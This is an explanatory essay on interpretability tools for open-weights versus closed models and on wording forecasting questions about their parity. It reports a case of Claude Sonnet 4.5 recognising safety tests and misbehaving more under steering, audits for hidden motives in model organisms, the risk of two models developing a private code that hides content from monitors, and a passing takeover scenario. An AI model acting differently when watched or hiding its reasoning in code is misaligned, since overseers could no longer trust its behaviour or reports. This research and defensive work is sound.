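# Forecasting when open-weights models will have interpretability tools comparable to those of closed frontier labs

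## Open-weights models and the tools for reading their internals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process, rather than a person, sets these numbers, so engineers can know exactly how they built a model and still not know how it reaches a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the calculations inside the model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets a person predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

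Interpretability researchers work under very unequal conditions. Closed frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their leading models private and can use any tool they like on those models. Outsiders mostly work on open-weights models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Google DeepMind belongs to both groups, since it keeps its Gemini models closed but releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models. When outsiders' tools will be as good as the labs' own depends a good deal on what the tools are and what it takes to make them.

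### What open weights allow

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of a few thousand numbers for that token, called an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation.

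Someone who has the weights can stop this process at any point. They can record an activation, overwrite it and let the model continue, calculate how sensitive the output is to each number, or train the model further. Evaluators call this white-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it roughly this way. A paying customer of a closed model normally has black-box access, which means they can only send text and receive text. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations still use black-box access. Some providers also return the probability of an output, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes as a grey box. The customer can ask a closed model to explain itself, but the explanation is only more output. Every tool below starts from an activation, so the customer can't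 use any of them.

Open-weights models differ from open-source ones in that a company can publish the parameters but withhold the training data and code. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution" rather than an open model, and points out that without the data nobody outside can study how it shaped the model's assumptions. The missing data matters less for interpretability tools, because most need only activations, which anyone with the weights can produce from public text. Insiders still have some advantage. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as an earlier Gemma's training data, which outsiders could not have done. But *SAEPO* (2026) reports that a tool trained on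 ordinary educational web text still closely reconstructed Qwen3-1.7B's activations on mathematics and code, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the originals.

### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a classifier for one property, for example whether a prompt asks for something harmful. It takes in an activation x, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

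p = logistic(w · x + b)

To fit w and b, a researcher needs activations from texts with the property and from texts without it. The number can be small. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used 100 texts of each kind for each of nine properties, including toxicity and sycophancy. Probes that they fitted separately for four open models reached an average AUROC of 0.963 on new texts. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.)

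Probes are trained on labeled examples, so they can only detect things that someone thought of beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe detects a correlation, which the model may not use. If the lies in a probe's training set happened to be evasive, for example, the probe might detect evasive phrasing instead of lying.

Steering works in the other direction: it changes the model's behaviour instead of reading its state. The simplest recipe takes two sets of texts, averages the activations in each, and subtracts:

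v = mean(activations with the property) − mean(activations without it)

The researcher then shifts the model's activations along v while it generates text. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) computed such directions from 100 pairs of sentences, one in English and one in another European language, and used them to switch the language in which Gemma 2 replied. The method requires no training and hardly any computation beyond running the model.

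### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require a person to name the concept first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to extract a list of concepts from the model without that step.

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting the numbers one at a time works poorly. The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment. If so, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called its dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept.

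Let x be an activation of n numbers and M the number of features, with M much larger than n. The encoder turns x into M feature values, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and the columns of D are the dictionary directions. The function σ enforces sparsity, meaning that it makes most of the M values zero. Lieberum and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, together with a penalty on the total size of f (the L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep the K largest values and zero the rest. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate learned threshold for each feature, keep any value above it unchanged and zero everything below. For the JumpReLU version the quantity to minimise in training is

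L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of non-zero features.

In a toy example, an activation has four numbers, x = (6, 9, 8, 1), and the dictionary has six features. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the constants to zero, use the same directions for the encoder and decoder (a real SAE learns them separately), and keep the top two values. Feature 2 stands for French text and feature 5 for medicine.

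| Feature | Direction | Score on x | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| 2, French | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5, medicine | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 6.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 9 times the French direction to 10 times the medicine direction and gets (6, 9, 8, 0). Only the last number is wrong, by 1, so the reconstruction loss is 1. Keeping all six values would have given a loss of about 138, because the directions overlap and the decoder would count the same content several times.

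The number of features to use depends on the penalty weight λ, so no single number is correct. Adding feature 4 with a value of 1 would make the reconstruction perfect. If λ is 2, the total loss is 1 + 4 = 5 with two features and 0 + 6 = 6 with three, so the third feature is left out. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 2 and 1.5, so the third feature is included.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of unlabeled text. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one stands for, usually by collecting the passages where its value is highest and having a language model write a description.

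SAEs have well-known faults. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, so the SAE had missed much of the information in the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues also report that SAEs trained on chats have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, but SAEs trained on general web text tend to lack one, which is a problem for a tool that people hope to use for safety.

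### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model calculated it. To study the calculation, researchers use transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed as stand-ins for the MLP. A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input. It does this through a wide layer of features, only a few of which are active.

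Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the output at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of layers 1 to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)

Replacing the MLPs with these produced a replacement model built from features. For one 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

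An attribution graph is a diagram of how such a replacement gets from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoders failed to capture. An arrow from one feature to another is weighted by the value of the first feature times the strength of its connection to the second. The raw graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes the unimportant ones. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

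In one example, the model has to finish the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it writes "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, which run through features for writing that word's first letter and meet at the output. To check a graph like this, the researchers change a feature and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They generally did, with some deviations. An important limitation is that the method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

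The inputs are a prompt, the model's weights, and transcoders for its layers. Training the transcoders takes the most compute, but it requires no labelled text.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, is a pair of models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description.

### Why a dictionary does not carry over to another model

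A dictionary is a list of directions in the activations of one layer of one model, and those directions mean nothing in other layers or models. If a dictionary worked on every model, a lab would publish one, everybody would have it, and there would be little to forecast.

An SAE trained on one model sometimes cannot take another model's activations as input because they differ in length. An activation in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, while one in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 4,096. Even within a single model, the norms of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. For comprehensive coverage, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma models and a few layers of a third.

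A deeper problem remains even when the sizes match. Training starts from random numbers, so two models need not use the same axes. Suppose a second toy model holds the same information as the first, but its coordinates are rotated so that (6, 9, 8, 1) becomes (9, −6, −1, 8). The two highest scores in the old dictionary now belong to features 1 and 4 instead of French and medicine, and the reconstruction loss rises from 1 to 37. Anyone who knew the rotation could undo it and recover the right answer.

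The feature spaces of different real models seem to match, at least roughly, once one is rotated. This idea goes back at least to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across* (2024), which proposes it as a hypothesis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested it on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small model, that differed in their random starting point. An SAE from one copy failed on the others at most internal layers, where it did worse than a constant guess at the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models, the same SAE explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance. McCann has not tested models above 10 billion parameters, and a single rotation may not be enough for them, let alone for models with different designs and training data.

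Feature labels are even less portable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the SAE's random initialization. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal, which makes the low overlap less of a problem. Still, a label for "feature 19,604" applies only to one training run of one SAE, so a list of labels is useless without the SAE it belongs to.

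One large exception is that a dictionary often still works after its own model is changed. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on the raw versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B mostly worked on the chat versions too. They failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version had moved unusually far from the original. Where a dictionary needed repair, training it on 5 million more tokens worked about as well as training a new one on 800 million. *DLM-Scope* (2026) has a similar result for a model that fills in masked words instead of writing left to right, except at its deepest layer. Reinforcement learning also seems to do little harm. *SAEPO* reports that 94 to 97 per cent of the 1,000 most active features were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. A dictionary can even remain usable after half of its model's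 weights are deleted. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the published SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained after careful pruning, against 1.1 per cent before. So one good set of tools can serve a whole line of models descended from the same original, but this does not carry over to a new model trained from scratch.

Outsiders may instead be able to transfer tools between models. Chen and colleagues used a simple linear map to move SAEs from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. The transferred SAEs did better than random but clearly worse than a properly trained SAE, leaving as much as 42 per cent of the variance unexplained between Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. They were more useful as a starting point for further training, saving 30 to 50 per cent of the computing on a pair of small Pythia models. Kim and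 colleagues built a shared space to which each model connects through its own small adapter. Probes trained on four models then worked almost as well on a fifth, OLMo-2-7B (AUROC 0.959), and 10,000 matched text positions were enough to connect it.

This is the best evidence that the problem might shrink, but Kim and colleagues first screened out incompatible models. Candidates matched at either 90 per cent or more, or 5 per cent or less. The largest model they connected had under 15 billion parameters. Fitting such an adapter also requires activations from both models. A closed lab could therefore connect its private model to an open one, but outsiders could not, even with the lab's dictionary, because they have no activations from the closed model to align it with.

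### The idea, the code and the trained tools

People outside a lab need three things to use its method on a given open model: a description detailed enough to build from, working code to train and apply the tool, and the trained tool itself, which consists of matrices fitted to that model. These may become available at different times.

The scarce resource depends on the method. A linear probe is a simple idea that takes a few lines of code in any statistics package, but good sets of labelled examples are scarce. For SAEs and transcoders, engineering and computing power are scarce.

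Anthropic published the method for cross-layer transcoders, along with guidance on implementation and the code for the visual interface. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that Anthropic did not release its training framework, and they wrote their own. Their library trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. The code for drawing graphs is also public, but it only works on a model that already has transcoders. The largest such model listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page is a Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The owner of an unlisted model can use the method and code for free but still has to train the transcoders.

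Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue where people can browse features and try steering, listed about forty models in November 2026. Nearly all had 32 billion parameters or fewer. The list did not include Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which Stanford HAI counts among the two most powerful open-weights models.

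## Writing the question so that it can be resolved

People can agree on every fact about today's open tools and still disagree about whether they match the labs' own. Someone could answer yes because a Gemma 3 model has public transcoders, or no because the far larger Kimi K3 is missing from Neuronpedia's catalogue.

The question can be resolved only if it defines "usable" and "comparable". A tool might be usable because anyone can download it, or because it helps people find things they would otherwise miss. "Comparable" might refer to the kinds of tool, the models they work on, or what people discover with them. Eric Ho of Goodfire, an interpretability company, predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028, but nobody can score that forecast without a definition of "fully decode".

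The question splits into three targets, roughly in order of difficulty:

- Method parity: every kind of tool that a closed frontier lab publishes exists for some open-weights model within six months.
- Coverage parity: the strongest open-weights model has a full public set of tools within six months of its own release.
- Result parity: people using open tools on a frontier-sized open-weights model find planted behaviours about as often as a closed lab reports for its own models.

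Method parity could occur on a small model that hardly anyone uses, and coverage parity could occur even if nobody has shown that the tools are helpful. Result parity is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to check because half the comparison happens inside a closed lab.

### How earlier questions went wrong

Vague wording can distort a forecast well before the question is resolved. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a betting market on US forces entering Iran. Traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter did not count, so the price of Yes fell almost to zero. The system that settles the market then resolved it Yes. The traders knew about the operation but misjudged how someone else would read the word "entering".

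The forecasting site Metaculus annuls about 8 per cent of its questions, meaning that it cancels them without an answer, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They also had AI agents write 1,499 questions and asked an expert to resolve 100 of them by hand. The expert annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the figures needed.

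The closest precedent for a parity question is *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which covered several years. Metaculus resolved it No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, then annulled 2026 and closed the question on 21 October 2025. Whatever the reason for the annulment, "frontier" is a weak criterion because the frontier moves with every closed release, and someone has to decide each year how close to it an open model must be. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (Metaculus, 2023) avoided this problem by naming the original GPT-4 as the comparator and the end of 2024 as the deadline, and it resolved Yes.

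A parity question can adapt that solution by freezing the comparator for one year at a time, because the labs keep inventing tools and a comparator from 2026 would soon be out of date. The 2027 question then covers tools published in 2027, and a new question covers 2028.

A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had the title *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* But according to its description, the market would resolve Yes once the research community agreed that GPT-2 was solved, with no partial answers, and would otherwise stay open indefinitely. When the price was 33 per cent, a reader could take it for the share already solved or for the chance of ever solving it. A commenter pointed out the mismatch and advised the creator to change the title, and probably to cancel the market.

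Even with a better title, the market would have defined "solved" inconsistently. One sentence of its text defined it as sufficiently understanding most of GPT-2's computations, and another as fully understanding all of them. Specialists have no agreed definition either. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for pursuing full understanding but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of it. It also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available metrics. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no human can hold all of a model's detail in mind.

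The essay suggests a way to fix the market. One of its proposed tests replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from written explanations of its features, then checks whether the model still performs as well. A resolvable question could therefore be whether, by the end of 2028, anyone will publish explanations of GPT-2's features that pass this test with less than a 5 per cent loss of accuracy. The 5 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but two people could check the result independently and get the same answer.

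A third case is a forum dispute over a market on whether anyone would fully understand a model by 2028. A reader asked whether it should resolve Yes if a misaligned AI took over and then solved the problem for itself. The creator had not thought of this, and decided that work by AI assistants would count but that after a takeover the answer would be "N/A, or maybe NO". The rule on AI help mattered a great deal, even if the takeover scenario sounds far-fetched, because the reader expected any success by 2028 to depend heavily on such help. The creator could have settled this by including one sentence about AI work in the original text.

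Better wording could not have fixed the second part of the dispute. The creator wanted the market price to show whether full understanding was a good research goal. Alex Gibson objected that the research could be worthwhile even if it missed the goal. Gibson doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but thought that rigorous work on small systems could test the assumptions behind SAEs. The creator answered that a market needs a clear cutoff somewhere. I think both points hold and apply here too. A No on coverage parity would not mean that open interpretability research had failed.

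Some interpretability questions resolve cleanly but measure something weaker than their titles suggest. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) relied on a public list by the researcher Neel Nanda. The creator named one online copy of the list as the source and a second as a backup, and set a rule for what to do if both failed. At the deadline the creator counted 29 problems out of 200 and resolved the market at 14 per cent. The count included any problem with existing work on it, which is a much weaker standard than "solved".

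The opposite approach is to keep the interesting concept and appoint a judge. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful* depends on whether the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky personally judges that anyone has found a pattern inside a language model that was unknown to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The question can be resolved as long as he is willing to decide, but traders have to forecast his opinion as well as the research. It seems better to save judges for borderline cases.

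### When the clock starts and stops

A six-month limit requires a rule for measuring lags. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag in model capabilities as the time between a closed model first reaching some benchmark score and an open model reaching the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores when it was released on 12 September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, so the lag was 4.3 months.

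This lag can be dated to either the closed release in September 2024 or the open release in January 2025. Measuring forward from the closed release shows how long outsiders took to catch up with what the labs had then. If we measure backward from the open release, the lag is how long ago closed labs had reached the level of the best open achievement. The study measures backward because those lags are already known, while today's forward lags are not over yet.

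For a forecast, though, backward measurement has a serious flaw, because it can't detect that one side has stopped releasing anything. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* takes the release date of the best open model in 2027 and subtracts the release date of the first closed model that was as good. A commenter called a delay above 24 months almost impossible, because R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. But if open developers had released nothing after R1, the formula would still give a delay of under two months in 2027, or in 2040, however far ahead the closed labs had gone.

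The parity targets need to measure time forward from a public event. The method lag runs from when a closed lab publishes a method until working public code and trained tools exist for an open-weights model. It excludes the internal-use lag, the time the lab used the method before publishing it, because outsiders rarely know when that use began. The labs' real lead is longer than the method lag by that unknown amount. The coverage lag starts when an open-weights model is released, so it doesn't involve closed labs.

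Forward clocks have their own drawback, because some are still running when the forecaster checks them. Imagine six published methods. Four reached an open model after 2, 3, 5 and 9 months. The other two were published 4 and 10 months ago and have no open version yet. A forecaster who drops these two finds that three of the remaining four, or 75 per cent, reached an open model within six months. That figure is too optimistic because the 10-month-old method has already missed the six-month limit, and slow methods are the most likely to be dropped. Counting both as failures is also wrong, because the 4-month-old method still has two months left.

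The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each unfinished case up to the age at which it was last observed. Each time a method arrives, the share still waiting falls by 1/n of its current value, where n is the number of methods under observation at that age.

| Age in months | What happened | Methods under observation | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open version | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
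| 3 | Open version | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 4 | Unfinished, leaves the count | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | Open version | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 9 | Open version | 2 | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 10 | Unfinished, leaves the count | 1 | 22% |

At six months, 44 per cent of cases are still unfinished, so the estimated chance of arriving in time is 56 per cent rather than 75. This method assumes that unfinished cases resemble finished ones, so 56 per cent is too high if recent tools cost far more to train than older ones.

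### Resolution text for method parity

The texts below borrow some rules from existing markets. Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* counts a model as open if people can get the weights without screening, even if the training data stays private. Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* has a vague central term, but it sensibly resolves No by default if the answer is hard to tell.

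Each question needs a default resolution because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, it is hard to prove that an obscure technical event did not happen. A web search would show whether the US had attacked Greenland, but it could miss an uploaded transcoder. Each question therefore lists where the resolver should look. The resolver also has to save copies of the evidence, since a web page may have changed a month later.

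> Will every new kind of interpretability tool that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishes in 2027 exist for an open-weights model within six months? A tool counts if it reads or changes a language model's internal state and the lab reports using it on one of its own closed models. It is a new kind if its input or output differs from those of linear probes, steering vectors, SAEs, transcoders, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders. A better way to train one of these is not a new kind. A resolver, named in advance and independent of the three labs, adds each tool to a public list within 14 days of publication and never revises the entry. The tool exists for an open-weights model once anyone can download working code and any trained parts for a model with at least 1 billion parameters, without applying for access. Anyone can have made them, including AI agents. Each tool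 has 183 days from the lab's publication, so the last possible deadline is 1 July 2028. The resolver uses upload dates on GitHub and Hugging Face to decide whether a tool met its deadline. On the deadline, the resolver searches both sites and Neuronpedia and archives the results. A tool that the resolver cannot find there, or cannot get to run on its own example within a working day, counts as missing. One missing tool makes the answer No. If the labs publish no new kind of tool in 2027, the resolver annuls the question.

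The word "every" makes Yes less likely as the list of tools grows. If each tool independently has an 85 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance of Yes is 72 per cent with two tools but only 44 per cent with five. Disputes will probably centre on what counts as a new kind of tool, so the resolver has to decide that before anyone knows whether an open version will appear.

### Resolution text for coverage parity

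Coverage parity requires a rule for picking the strongest open-weights model, because reputation doesn't settle which one that is. Kimi K3 is a strong candidate, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open models for cyber skills in October 2026. Choosing one over the other could change how the question resolves.

> Will the strongest open-weights model of mid-2028 have a full public set of interpretability tools within six months of its release? The strongest model is the one with the highest score on Epoch AI's general capabilities index on 31 July 2028, among open-weights models released by 30 June 2028. In a tie, the earlier release counts. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the resolver uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and if neither index exists, the resolver annuls the question. A full set consists of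 transcoders for every layer, with code for attribution graphs; SAEs for at least three layers, with written descriptions of their features; a natural language autoencoder for at least one layer; and linear probes and steering vectors for at least ten properties, including deception. The SAEs and transcoders must explain at least 80 per cent of the variance in what they reconstruct or predict, on text outside their training data. Tools made for an earlier version of the model count if they reach that figure on the released version. Different groups may supply different parts. The deadline is 183 days after the model's release, and 30 December 2028 at the latest. The resolver, named in advance and independent of the model's developer, checks Hugging Face, GitHub, Neuronpedia and the developer's own site, and archives what is there. Announcements of future tools do not count. If a part is missing,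 or its quality is in doubt and the resolver cannot confirm it within a week, the answer is No.

The rule about earlier versions could matter a lot, because a model derived from a well-covered one might have most of its set at release.

The question could resolve Yes while the newest open-weights model still lacks tools. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says leading models in general stay on top for a median of about seven weeks. If open-weights models replace one another nearly as fast, tools that arrive in the sixth month will be for a model that has already lost first place.

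### Resolution text for result parity

Result parity depends on tests with model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know the behaviour try to find it.

By 31 December 2028, will auditors with open tools find planted behaviours in a frontier-sized open-weights model about as often as a closed lab's auditors do in its own models? The comparator is the most recent success rate that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published by 30 June 2028 for auditors using interpretability tools on model organisms made from its closed models. If the lab reports several rates, the highest counts. The open test must include at least 100 audits, covering at least ten planted behaviours, in an open-weights model with at least 1 trillion total parameters. Its auditors may use only interpretability tools that anyone can download, but otherwise work under the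 lab's published conditions, including its time limit, scoring rules and policy on questioning the model. They may be AI agents if the lab's auditors were. The answer is Yes if a public report released by the deadline gives a success rate no more than 10 percentage points below the comparator. If several reports qualify, the one with the most audits counts. Three judges, named in advance and independent of the labs, decide by majority whether the two tests are alike enough to compare. If they cannot tell, or if nobody runs such a test, the answer is No. If no lab has published a comparator, the judges annul the question.

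The 10-point margin defines "about as often". Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* similarly defined parity on a science benchmark as a gap of at most 7 points, and specified in advance that exactly 7 would count.

Chance can easily produce a gap of this size. The researcher leogao calculates that a survey needs about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point rise. If open and closed auditors each succeeded half the time, the open auditors would still fall more than 10 points behind in about 20 per cent of comparisons with 20 audits on each side, and in about 7 per cent with 100 on each side. Repeated audits of the same behaviour are not independent, so the real error would be larger. The question's resolution text cannot make a closed lab run more audits.

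A lab might also publish no rate. Metaculus annulled its question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which depended on an official finding about a model's training compute, although forecasters had put the chance of Yes at 90 per cent. Anyone forecasting result parity should therefore separately estimate the chance that a usable comparator will exist and the chance of Yes if it does.

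## Finding out what closed labs can do now

Answering the result-parity question requires a success rate from a closed lab, and Anthropic published one in May 2026. Auditors looking for a hidden motive in a Claude model found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and less than 3 per cent without one. These rates are the closest thing to a numerical standard for open tools, but they come from a single experiment on one of Anthropic's smaller models.

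The rest of the evidence is mostly case studies, which labs publish in papers and system cards (documents about a new model and its safety tests). A lab can leave out any method it wants to keep private, so these sources show only the minimum that insiders can do, and any higher estimate is an inference.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

In 2025 Anthropic used steering to check the safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the figures from the system card. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in more than 80 per cent of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between its activations on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and on the same sentence announcing a real one. When they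 steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Steering with random directions neither reduced the mentions of tests nor increased misbehaviour.

This result has two readings. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the behaviour depended on the directions but not why, so it can't establish which reading is right.

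As a standard for open tools, this one is easy to meet, because anyone can steer an open-weights model in the same way today.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

NLAs are harder to copy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with three copies of one language model. The target, which is the model under study, stays frozen. The activation verbaliser (AV) learns to turn one of the target's activations into a few short passages of text. The activation reconstructor (AR) learns to turn that text back into the activation.

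The AV receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token in it. The researchers swap the placeholder's own numbers for the activation, scaled by a constant. The AV then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The AR reads the explanation and nothing else. It keeps only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its final state into a reconstruction. With x for the activation, z for the text and x̂ for the reconstruction, the process is

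x → AV → z → AR → x̂

and the error is ‖x − x̂‖², the same squared distance as for an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so an AR that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies can't do either job. The AV writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. Training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the AV to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the AR to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 saw only the text,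 so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that this builds unknown biases into the NLA.

Reinforcement learning then improves on the guesses. In the version for open models, the AV writes several explanations of the same activation, and the AR reconstructs the activation from each. The AV's reward is the negative of the reconstruction error, so training makes explanations with lower error more likely. Meanwhile, the AR learns to predict the true activation from the same explanations. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

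The toy activation from the SAE example, (6, 9, 8, 1), shows what this reward does and doesn't encourage. (Real NLAs rescale every activation to length 1 first.)

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "French text" | (0, 9, 0, 0) | −101 |
| "French text about medicine" | (6, 9, 8, 0) | −1 |
| "French text about medicine, from a letter to a king" | (6, 9, 8, 0) | −1 |
| A garbled string that the AR has learned to decode | (6, 9, 8, 1) | 0 |

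The second explanation gets a higher reward than the first, as it should. But if mentioning a letter to a king doesn't affect the AR's output, inventing one doesn't lower the reward. A private code between the two models would get the highest reward.

### What keeps the text honest

A private code is a real danger, since some runs in early experiments without the warm start ended in garbled text even as the FVE went up. The warm start prevents this by first training the AV to write readable summaries, and a KL penalty helps keep it from drifting away from them.

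To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should destroy any code hidden in the wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

The more serious problem in practice is that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Explanations get broad themes right more often than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim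 is true.

All of these checks concern claims about the input, where someone can look up the answer. That isn't possible when an NLA explanation describes the model as planning to deceive a grader. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the AV may hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points.

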